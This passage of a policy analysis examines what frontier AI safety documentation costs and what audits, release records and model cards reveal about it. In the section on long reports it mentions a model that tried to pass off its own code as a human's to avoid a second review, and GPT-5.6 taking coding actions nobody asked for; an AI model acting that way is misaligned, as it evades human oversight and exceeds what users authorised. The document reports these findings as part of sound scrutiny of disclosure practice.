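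The estimates of the work itself look more doubtful when compared with the documents that developers now have to write. At a salary of €200,000, or about €96 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year, €30,000 pays for roughly 310 hours. Dividing those hours among the 20 items in METR's summary of the EU Model Report would allow less than 16 hours for each, including legal checks and redaction, and leave none for the safety framework. That might be enough time to describe the model's architecture, but probably not to explain why the company accepts the remaining risk.

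The testing budget may also be too small. The memo's two research scientists would work about 1,040 hours in three months, or 1,850 hours on the largest model. For some models, METR's sample framework would require thousands of hours of adversarial testing for a single safeguard against biological and chemical misuse. The Future Society counted only work beyond what developers already did, and some developers would have done much of this testing anyway. But for a developer that would not have, this one commitment could take all of the scientists' time.

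The memo's estimate covers one assessment per model and no updates, whereas the Code can require an updated report every six months. If a developer repeated all the internal and external evaluations twice in a year, the cost for the largest model would rise from €1.4 million to about €3.5 million, or 0.18% of the original investment. Even under several unfavourable assumptions, assessment costs little compared with building a very large model.

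The memo's broad conclusion is more reliable than its individual prices. Compliance would have to cost about €20 million, or 14 times the estimate, to reach 1% of the investment in the largest model. The Future Society used this conclusion to argue for stricter rules, but some of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and frequent repeat evaluations, raise the estimate and so work against its argument. The estimate is still a poor guide to the cost of documentation, because its price for the reports comes from another source and most of the total is for other work.

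### Hours for US filings

American estimates start from hours instead of a share of investment. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting requirements for companies with very powerful models or computing clusters. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required them to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and the results of adversarial testing, according to *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

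The bureau estimated that its survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, of which it expected between zero and 15. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report, which is about two weeks of work for one person. This could be realistic for collecting test results that a company already has, but not for running new tests. The hours per company also depend heavily on the number of companies, and with only five, each would have spent 1,000 hours a year.

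The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Her lower figure would come to more than $1,700 an hour if the work took only 333 hours, so she must have assumed much more work. But running a payments company gives her no special knowledge of what a frontier developer would have to report, and trade groups have an obvious interest in a high estimate.

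*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take a frontier developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, and opposed the bill, got these figures by asking several leading language models to read it and estimate the hours. He describes the first-year result as effectively a full-time job. At 2,080 hours per full-time year, the range is equivalent to about half to one and a third full-time jobs.

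A language model can list the tasks in a bill, which may help an official who has forgotten some. But nobody could test the models' cost estimates, because no developer had kept records of compliance with this bill. The wide range of estimates could mean that the law's cost is unpredictable, as Rinehart infers, but it could just as well mean that the estimates were guesses. If each one assumed a different number of staff or amount of existing paperwork, they would vary even for a perfectly clear law.

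The bill has also changed since June 2025, when it was still in committee. That version required regular third-party audits, which the final law does not. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, while the heavier duties now depend on a company's revenue. The final law also requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of internal-use risk every quarter, a duty that Rinehart's article does not list. The hours estimated for the earlier version could therefore be too high or too low for the final law.

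The table converts these hours to euros so that they can be compared with the European figures. It uses The Future Society's two salary rates, €96 for an operations or legal officer and €204 for a research scientist.

| Estimate | Hours per company | At €96 an hour | At €204 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, if 15 companies report | 333 a year | €32,000 | €68,000 |
| Rinehart, first year | 1,070 to 2,810 | €103,000 to €270,000 | €219,000 to €574,000 |
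| Rinehart, each later year | 280 to 1,600 | €27,000 to €154,000 | €57,000 to €327,000 |

These amounts cover salaries only, without benefits, office costs or outside advisers. The choice of wage can matter as much as the number of hours. Economists working for the state of California estimated the cost of its new privacy rules using an average wage of $56.40 an hour for clerical staff, compliance officers and lawyers. At that rate, 333 hours would cost less than $19,000. That average is probably too low for a frontier developer, which would need some of its best-paid specialists to check the answers.

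The highest amount in the table is about a thousandth of the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York, so specialists' time before a launch is likely to be a bigger constraint than money.

### Errors in official estimates

US agencies have to estimate burden hours, the time the public will spend complying, for every form they impose. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of these estimates. It found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The agencies' own reviewers had missed both errors. In 76 cases the agency had not converted the hours into money. The Commerce Department did not do so for its AI proposal either.

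Most of these forms had nothing to do with AI, and two large mistakes cannot show whether agencies usually guess too high or too low. They do show that an official estimate is weak evidence even when it looks precise, so the trade groups have reason to ask how the department reached 5,000 hours, but not to assume that the true number was higher.

Analysts at these agencies often rely on their own judgement, and few agencies check their estimates against actual costs after people begin to file. A frontier developer could get more accurate figures from time sheets that record drafting, legal review and testing separately and exclude work it was already doing before the law applied.

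### The cost of the next report

Developers will have to write many of these documents repeatedly, so the cost of the second report may matter more than the cost of the first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers this for models that companies use in-house, and proposes 15 questions about what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place and who is in charge. A developer would answer these whenever its use of the models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

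Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when the company would have to list its internal models, resolve any disagreements about which to include, and decide who reports what. After that, they argue, each further report should cost fairly little for a developer that already produces model cards, evaluation results and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). They present this as an expectation and say they did not analyse the time, staff or resources involved.

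The argument works well for several of the 15 questions. A company's list of prohibited uses or its rules for staff access may stay the same for a year, so a quarterly report could refer mainly to the previous one after someone confirms that nothing has changed. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers start with four questions if 15 are too many, and reuse text from the confidential summaries they already have to submit to California and New York.

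Other answers need fresh work every time. These include the share of the company's computing for answering queries that went to internal models during the month before the report, scores on tests of research ability and misalignment, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviewed. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that tests such as RE-Bench, which measures how well a model does AI research, are difficult to run reliably and need a lot of computing power, but they note that developers already report these scores when they release a model. However, a developer that runs a test at each release may not run it every 90 days on models it has no plans to sell.

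**Example – Four quarterly reports**

A hypothetical company spends 600 hours setting up its reporting. A later report takes 60 hours if nothing important has changed, but 300 if the company has started using a much more capable model, because staff then have to run new tests and try to defeat the safeguards.

In a quiet year, four reports take 240 hours, well under half the set-up time. If the company brings in a new model every quarter, they take 1,200 hours, twice the set-up time. The staff may use the same template in both years. The extra time goes into testing, most of which the company should do anyway before relying on a new model.

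Other forecasts also put costs lower in later years, though by differing amounts. In the CEPS estimate, maintaining a quality management system costs between 22% and 37% of the set-up price each year. The California economists assumed 15% to 30% for later privacy assessments. Rinehart's low estimate for later years is 26% of the low first-year estimate, and the high estimate is 57% of the high first-year estimate. These ratios make some saving on repeat paperwork plausible, but they come from assumptions, not from companies that had filed twice. They also cover whole compliance systems, so they don't show how much cheaper a second Model Report would be.

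Pressure to limit the time spent on repeat reports could make them worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that if significant changes are frequent, a company may rush its reports or fill them in improperly. Checking whether last quarter's answer is still true takes longer than copying it.

### Costs missing from the estimates

Delay could cost more than everything in The Future Society's table. Under the memo's assumptions, a 10^26 model has a 90% chance of failing its first external evaluation, and the two evaluations together would take six months. The Future Society counts the fees and salaries for that time but not the cost of waiting. If investors expect a return of 10% a year on the €1.99 billion investment, each month in which it earns nothing costs them about €16.6 million, almost 12 times the whole compliance estimate.

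That is close to a worst case, because a developer can begin evaluations before training ends and use its chips for other work while the evaluators finish. Some of the delay may also be worth having, since a model that fails a sound safety test should not go on sale. The paperwork adds only the days the company spends waiting for the document after the tests are complete.

Salaries also understate the cost of senior researchers' time. The Future Society reasonably starts with a high salary for the two scientists in its estimate, but it assumes that a company can hire two more people whenever it needs them. If only three people understand a dangerous-capability test, the company may be unable to replace a week of their time at any salary.

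The estimates also cover legal work incompletely. Renda and colleagues list legal costs among the limitations of their study. The Future Society's memo includes legal officers in its five-person team but no budget for an outside firm. A lawyer may have to read the whole report to decide what the public version can leave out, check that it agrees with the company's safety framework, and read it again after the engineers make corrections. The time this takes may depend more on how much the company fears a penalty than on the report's length.

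Finally, each estimate covers one law, while a large developer has to follow several. Adding the estimates together would count some work twice, but using only one would miss the work of adapting a document for each regulator. For example, if the analysis behind the internal-use summaries for California and New York takes 80 hours each quarter and preparing each state's version takes another 10, the developer would spend 400 hours a year, compared with 360 for one state alone and 720 if two teams did everything separately. A federal summary that also took 10 hours to prepare would save 40 hours a year if it replaced both state versions, or add 40 if it were required as well.

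## Audits of published frameworks and model reports

Several groups of researchers have scored AI companies' published documents against checklists. Their audits show which fields companies fill in and which they leave empty, but they can't show how much time anyone spent on the writing. Most of the audited documents predate SB 53 and the final EU Code.

### Three biology reports marked against STREAM

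*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed audit of model reports. It uses STREAM, a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, to mark OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so a low mark can't mean that a company ignored the standard. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports of the time. Other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about biology to compare.

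For most tests, two analysts separately noted the passages that supported each judgement, chose a mark and wrote a short reason. Only one analyst marked the Gemini report at this stage, because time was short. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and otherwise by majority vote, and sent the results to each company's safety team for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion was meant to capture. People new to the standard might have marked the reports differently.

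Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report fully met eight, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. These totals combine the best marks from any test in any report, so they don't describe any one company's published report, and individual tests received lower marks.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
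| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The two o3 results show that reporting can vary within a single document. It also varied between companies that used the same test. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all ran a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether models can identify what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

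### What a missing detail costs the reader

OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, which measures how well a model can rescue a failed virus experiment. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better than o1.

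A model that recognises one correct answer but is unsure about the others gets the point in the easier format but not in the harder one. The easier format can therefore hide a difference between two models. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with a slightly different set of questions. Still, an official who relied on the o3 report would have seen no sign of a nine-point improvement in a dangerous skill.

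OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not explain how the format might affect the result, as it had clearly done for ProtocolQA in the same report. A sentence or two would have been enough to warn readers not to treat the tie as proof of equal ability, though only a second test could measure the size of the difference.

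The Gemini report shows the value of a human baseline. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added human scores from published research. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests, and on the other three the gap was plausibly within the margin of error.

Copying those scores takes little time, but someone has to check that they are comparable. Reed and colleagues point out that the human experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did. The added baseline therefore makes the model look better against the experts than it should.

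Anthropic published no sample question from one of its tests, a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, which greatly affects how worrying a high score is.

### Fields that every company left empty

None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that the companies may not have thought of these items or may have had practical reasons to leave them out.

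The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025) recommends including one example question for each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to the forum, an industry body, but none of them followed this advice in the reports they published over the next three months. OpenAI had printed redacted questions in an earlier study, so it knew how to do it. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare a specific recommendation with what its intended users did next, though three reports are a small sample and the guidance was new when OpenAI's o3 report came out.

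A full account of elicitation is harder to publish because it could help attackers or competitors. Stating what would have changed the conclusion is also difficult, because a company has to decide in advance how to weigh its evidence. Anthropic published thresholds for many individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher risk level. Some companies prefer to judge all the evidence together, and Reed and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons for this. They recommend that such a company publish an indicative list of warning signs, which it could later revise.

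### Reporting since STREAM appeared

There is little public evidence that developers have adopted STREAM since its publication in August 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but they examined reports from only one season and recommended that others repeat the exercise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of model cards and system cards in general as uneven.

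By September 2026, readers still had trouble comparing models. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that companies often ran different tests. Even when two companies reported the same benchmark, they might have used different versions, tools or settings. The companies could have followed STREAM exactly and still produced results that can't be compared, because a reporting standard does not tell a company which tests to run.

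Another standard for evaluators is AEF-1, which SecureBio developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, some of whose staff helped to write STREAM, now tests models before release under AEF-1. It uses the standard to keep its assessments independent and transparent, so an evaluator could follow both AEF-1 and STREAM.

A new audit of 2026 reports might find that companies had filled the gaps, but the reason would be hard to establish. The three items missing in spring 2025 all have close counterparts in the EU Code, so if they now appear in public reports, the Code is at least as likely a cause as STREAM. A citation of STREAM, or a completed copy of its form, would be much better evidence of its influence, and a company could provide either with almost no effort.

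### A form that companies did complete

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers more direct evidence of use, because its researchers ask companies to submit reports on their practices. They then score each company on 100 indicators, ranging from training data and computing power to the effects of a model after release. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports, and the researchers themselves gathered the information on the other six, which included Anthropic and xAI.

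The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Much of the 2024 rise came from new information that companies disclosed in their reports, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This suggests that asking companies directly can get them to disclose information they would not otherwise publish.

The fall in scores is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. Mistral did not submit a report that year and its score dropped by 37 points, but Meta did submit one and still lost 29 points. Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

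Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than the others. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to effort, but companies that are already open may also be more willing to complete the form, and the scores can't be used to separate these effects. The scores also provide little evidence about the EU Code. Its signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

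The Index and the STREAM audit both found that companies publish many evaluation results but give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

### Marks for safety frameworks

Safety frameworks contain promises about future conduct, so auditors look at what a company commits to and how firmly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

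Stelling and colleagues scored companies' published frameworks against a deliberately demanding standard, so the results are not pass or fail marks. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. It is more useful to compare these scores with the 54% that a company would have earned by adopting the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion. Better wording was therefore already public, especially on governance, where the best commitments would have earned 75% and the median was 20%.

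The auditors read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, about 130 for each of their 780 marks. They published all of this, so readers can challenge individual marks, which matters because many were close calls. One step on the scale goes from 25% ("partially addressed") to 50% ("moderately addressed"). If all the criteria counted equally, raising three of them by that step would add more than a point to a company's total. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, so their order means very little.

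Stelling and colleagues disclose in their report that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that finished third.

Other auditors have ranked the same companies differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts gave Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework and Meta a C-. The experts could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute published only their average grades. The institute also gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D- in this category, although neither had published a framework. It explains that these two grades largely reflect Chinese regulation, so grades in this category don't depend only on the quality of a company's framework.

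Auditors can disagree about model reports as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) described Anthropic's biology reporting on Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed, partly because it covered more than ten evaluations. Under STREAM, no test in that report met even half of the applicable criteria. Both judgements can be right, since a company can run many tests and explain each one briefly. The institute also credited Google DeepMind with some human baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Reed and colleagues found none in the model's benchmark results. They may have looked at different tests or versions of the report.

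A company can get a high mark without being safe. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a danger threshold, for example, but not whether the company had set it low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. They also accepted every promise without checking whether the company kept it. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Conversely, a company with careful internal procedures but a short public document would score badly.

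### Borrowed text and borrowed structure

It is unclear whether companies have copied METR's example framework, because they can use the text without saying so. Researchers could search published frameworks for matching passages, but they would have to exclude wording that both METR and the company took from the law.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that the promise in Anthropic's compliance framework to publish changes and justifications within 30 days follows the language of SB 53 almost word for word. A similar sentence in another company's framework would probably come from the statute as well. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written by METR staff, explains the rules to employees of AI companies, so a company could learn from METR what to include without using METR's template.

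There is better evidence that the law has influenced which risks companies cover. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a preprint that he rewrote from an AI-generated draft, traces one example through OpenAI's documents. OpenAI listed persuasion as a major risk in 2023 and removed it in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to meet its obligations in California and the EU that covers harmful manipulation, which is much the same risk. The new rules brought the topic back, but OpenAI still had to work out what to say about it, and it describes its approach as exploratory.

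A framework may also resemble the rules because legislators borrowed from the companies. According to CSIS, the US state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a University of Oxford study by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, matched quotations from company documents to the safety measures in a draft of the Code, and listed separately the measures for which it found fewer than three relevant quotations. A match shows that a company had already written about the subject, but not that it was following the Code, which wasn't finished.

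### Changes that companies do not announce

An audit covers one version of a framework, but companies revise their frameworks often. Zhu collected 43 versions from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the threshold for action, the strength of the commitment or the person responsible. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn about the change.

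Those accounts omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not what had changed or in which direction. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce these clearly than changes that strengthened one.

An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the rows and spot-checked the rest. No second person coded the documents independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction of the changes is more credible because the experts on the *AI Safety Index* found a similar pattern, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally.

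A marked-up copy that shows every change makes a policy revision easier to check, and a word processor can produce one in minutes. Anthropic has published one with each revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. Zhu examined one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. A reader with only the written summaries would have missed or misunderstood two of those changes. Readers of a marked-up copy must still work out which edits matter.

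SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that companies should also have to list the changes, because a company can justify a revision without identifying every change.

### Frameworks written for SB 53

Nobody appears to have audited the SB 53 frameworks as a group. Anthropic announced its framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), shortly before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's older voluntary policy instead of this framework because they considered the older policy more comprehensive. A later auditor would have trouble tracing the new framework's history. According to Zhu, its changelog describes four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the first three from its website.

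The public evidence on compliance consists mostly of individual complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Although this is one group's allegation about one release, it shows that auditing compliance, unlike auditing wording, requires the auditor to compare the framework with the model report and decide what the company's promise required.

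California's SB 53 creates no routine check of this kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The advocacy group wants stricter federal rules, but its description fits the GPT-5.3-Codex case, which began with an outside complaint.

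Outside auditors also can't see some of the most important documents, such as the full model reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office and the internal-use risk summaries for California, which are normally due every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Companies that redact the documents they publish under SB 53 must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years (JD Supra, *California SB 53*).

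Published reports could become a less reliable guide to what companies document as the rules take effect. A company might give the AI Office a thorough account of its capability elicitation but publish one sentence about it, and an outside auditor would grade only that sentence. Officials with the full reports could score them against a checklist such as STREAM and publish how many companies met each criterion, without revealing what any company wrote.

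## What release records show about delay and length

Companies date their model reports and launch dates are public, so outsiders can see whether a report came out on time even if they don't know how many hours it took. Records from 2025 and 2026 show what developers did when a model was ready before its documentation, but seldom why they did it.

### Late and missing reports

Three large developers released models in 2025 without publishing a report on them at the same time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March, describing this first release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, and a spokesperson said there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card about six weeks later, despite its promise to share evaluation results.

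Google and OpenAI both cited the status of the model, and neither cited the cost of writing a report. OpenAI also published its o3 report that April, one of the most detailed of the season, so its staff could write a full report when the company decided a model needed one. Its handling of GPT-4.1 therefore seems to reflect a decision about which models deserve a report. Still, specialists such as biologists may have been busy with o3, and OpenAI would have had little reason to say so publicly.

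In 2026, developers did much of their writing after publishing the first version of a report. OpenAI updated its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 24 April to describe the safeguards for developers who use the model through its API. OpenAI treated most results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power per answer, and tested the Pro setting separately only where it expected a material difference.

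OpenAI published one system card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and another for the wider launch. The preview card opens with five key points, and OpenAI planned to continue testing before releasing the models more broadly. The launch card, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), has six key points. A month later, OpenAI issued *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which refers readers to the July launch card for the safeguards and adds tests of how the models behave with teenagers.

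OpenAI has continued this practice with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to roll out on 3 September 2026, according to AFP. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card, alongside two other addenda and a separate October update. An addendum saves staff from repeating themselves, but a reader who wants the full case for GPT-6.1 Terra has to read more than one document.

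| Model | Release | Report | Stated reason or later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card about three weeks later | Google called the release experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card about six weeks later | – |
| GPT-5.5 | By April 2026 | System card | Updated on 24 April |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | System card of 9 June; about 319 pages | Corrected on 11 and 25 June |
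| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | System card of 30 June | – |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview, then launch in July 2026 | Preview card, then card of 9 July; at least 79 pages | Update in August |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September 2026 | System card | Addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra |

### What a delay can mean

The length of a delay depends on how much work on the report is left when the model is ready and how many people the company assigns to it. If each person works on the report 40 hours a week, the delay in weeks is the hours of work left divided by the team's weekly hours (40 times the number of people).

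**Example – Two reports, ten weeks late**

If one company has 2,000 hours of work left on its report at launch and assigns five people to it, and another has 400 hours left and assigns one person, both will publish ten weeks after launch. The first report is delayed because it takes a lot of work. The second is delayed because it is understaffed, and five people would have finished it in two weeks. Outsiders who see only the launch and publication dates can't distinguish the two cases.

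A report that comes out on launch day is just as hard to interpret. The company may have started writing early, held the model back until the report was ready, or shortened the report to meet the launch date. If it held the model back, the report caused a delay that the public record doesn't show.

According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive note on the system card, access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of a US export-control directive. The card was already public, so documentation did not cause the interruption.

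Records of staff hours and the original launch plans would settle most of these cases. Without them, the best evidence comes from comparing releases by the same company, such as GPT-4.1 and o3, because the company's size and practices stay roughly the same.

### What fills a long report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is about four times as long as the GPT-5.6 card. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, and only a small group of vetted partners can use Mythos 5. The contents lists of the two cards show which sections account for the extra length. The page counts below are approximate because some sections start partway down a page.

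| Subject | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (pages) | GPT-5.6 (pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological capabilities | 16 | 11 |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| AI research and development | 17 | 11 |
| Alignment | 119 | 17 |
| Model welfare | 34 | No section |
| General capabilities | 56 | No section |

Anthropic wrote 45 pages on the first three subjects, which matter most for catastrophic misuse and runaway AI research, and OpenAI wrote 33. The gap is probably smaller than that, because Anthropic's cybersecurity pages include tests of its safeguards, while OpenAI describes its own in a separate section. Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's card covers alignment, the model's possible welfare, and ordinary benchmarks in areas such as coding and finance. These subjects may well deserve the space, but comparing total length would give a badly distorted picture of how carefully each company examined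 biological risk.

Length is also a poor guide to effort within a single report. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That equals about 80 A100 chips running for a year, but the section on it is about one page long. Anthropic's appendix has about nine pages of question-by-question results from automated interviews with its model, and software could probably lay these out with little human writing.

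A long report is some evidence of diligence. Filling 119 pages on alignment takes a lot of tests, and Anthropic included several unflattering cases, such as one in which its model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. A two-page report would have had no room for them. But a developer can test many things without explaining each one well, as the STREAM marks for Claude Opus 4 showed.

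Writing more documentation would not close some gaps. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast how often that model would produce forbidden content. It did not compare the forecast with actual results in the GPT-5.6 card because it had changed its method so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. To do so, its engineers will have to keep the method consistent or rerun the old one.

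### Finding the bad news

The opposite reading is that companies bury important findings in long documents. The opening pages of the two cards give this only partial support.

The first page of Anthropic's executive summary, which an official could read in ten minutes, contains a serious warning. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The same page says that the model responded worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm.

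OpenAI also began with its main findings, but put one of them at the end of a point that opens with cybersecurity, where a reader who skimmed the first sentence of each point would miss it. This finding was that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. OpenAI adds that the absolute rates are low, which may be why the finding did not get its own point.

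The best evidence for the burying theory is a safeguard in Fable 5. Anthropic had limited how well the model would help develop competing frontier models, for example with building the systems used for large training runs. The executive summary named the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but omitted this one, which appeared ten pages later in the introduction. Anthropic wrote there, in a passage that a reader quoted in the Hacker News thread *System Card*, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", so a researcher could have received deliberately weaker help without knowing it.

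That reader posted the passage less than an hour after someone shared the card on the site. Two days after publication, Anthropic revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which sends the request to one of its Opus models instead. The card's changelog contains no explanation. Public criticism plausibly prompted the change, but the company might also have found a technical problem.

People who read only the summary of a long card can therefore miss something that others find by searching the rest. Wide readership makes up for this when a famous model launches, because many people are searching the card. It offers less protection with the twentieth addendum of the year, and none with the unpublished reports that go to regulators, which only a few officials read.

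### Corrections after publication

The Fable 5 changelog also shows how much a company may have to fix after a launch. On 11 June, Anthropic corrected the model name from "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The correction mattered because the two versions perform differently on tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also corrected its statement of which setting gave the model's best result on a business simulation. On 25 June, it withdrew a description of a grading change on a design benchmark because the published scores came from runs without that change.

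The most important correction added the word "very" to the executive summary, which had described the risk from misalignment as "low" when the detailed analysis rated it "very low". The error remained for 16 days on the page most people would read first.

Anthropic later raised its assessment from very low to low in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain. Someone who compared that card with the uncorrected June summary would have seen "low" in both and missed the increase.

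These mistakes are typical of a long document finished in a hurry, but the changelog doesn't prove that haste caused them. A long list of corrections also doesn't show that a report is worse than others, because a company that quietly replaced the file would appear to have made no errors. Anthropic printed its errors on the second page with the date of each fix. Keeping a public changelog takes a little staff time after every launch, but without one nobody can tell which version an auditor or journalist used.

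### Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports

To avoid repeated paperwork, Anthropic separated its overall risk assessment from the launch of each model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite of its main voluntary safety policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and had been revised four times by July. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company spreads the material across documents with different timetables.

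| Document | When Anthropic writes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Once, with revisions | Risk thresholds, procedures and who makes decisions |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Once, with progress updates | Public goals for better safeguards |
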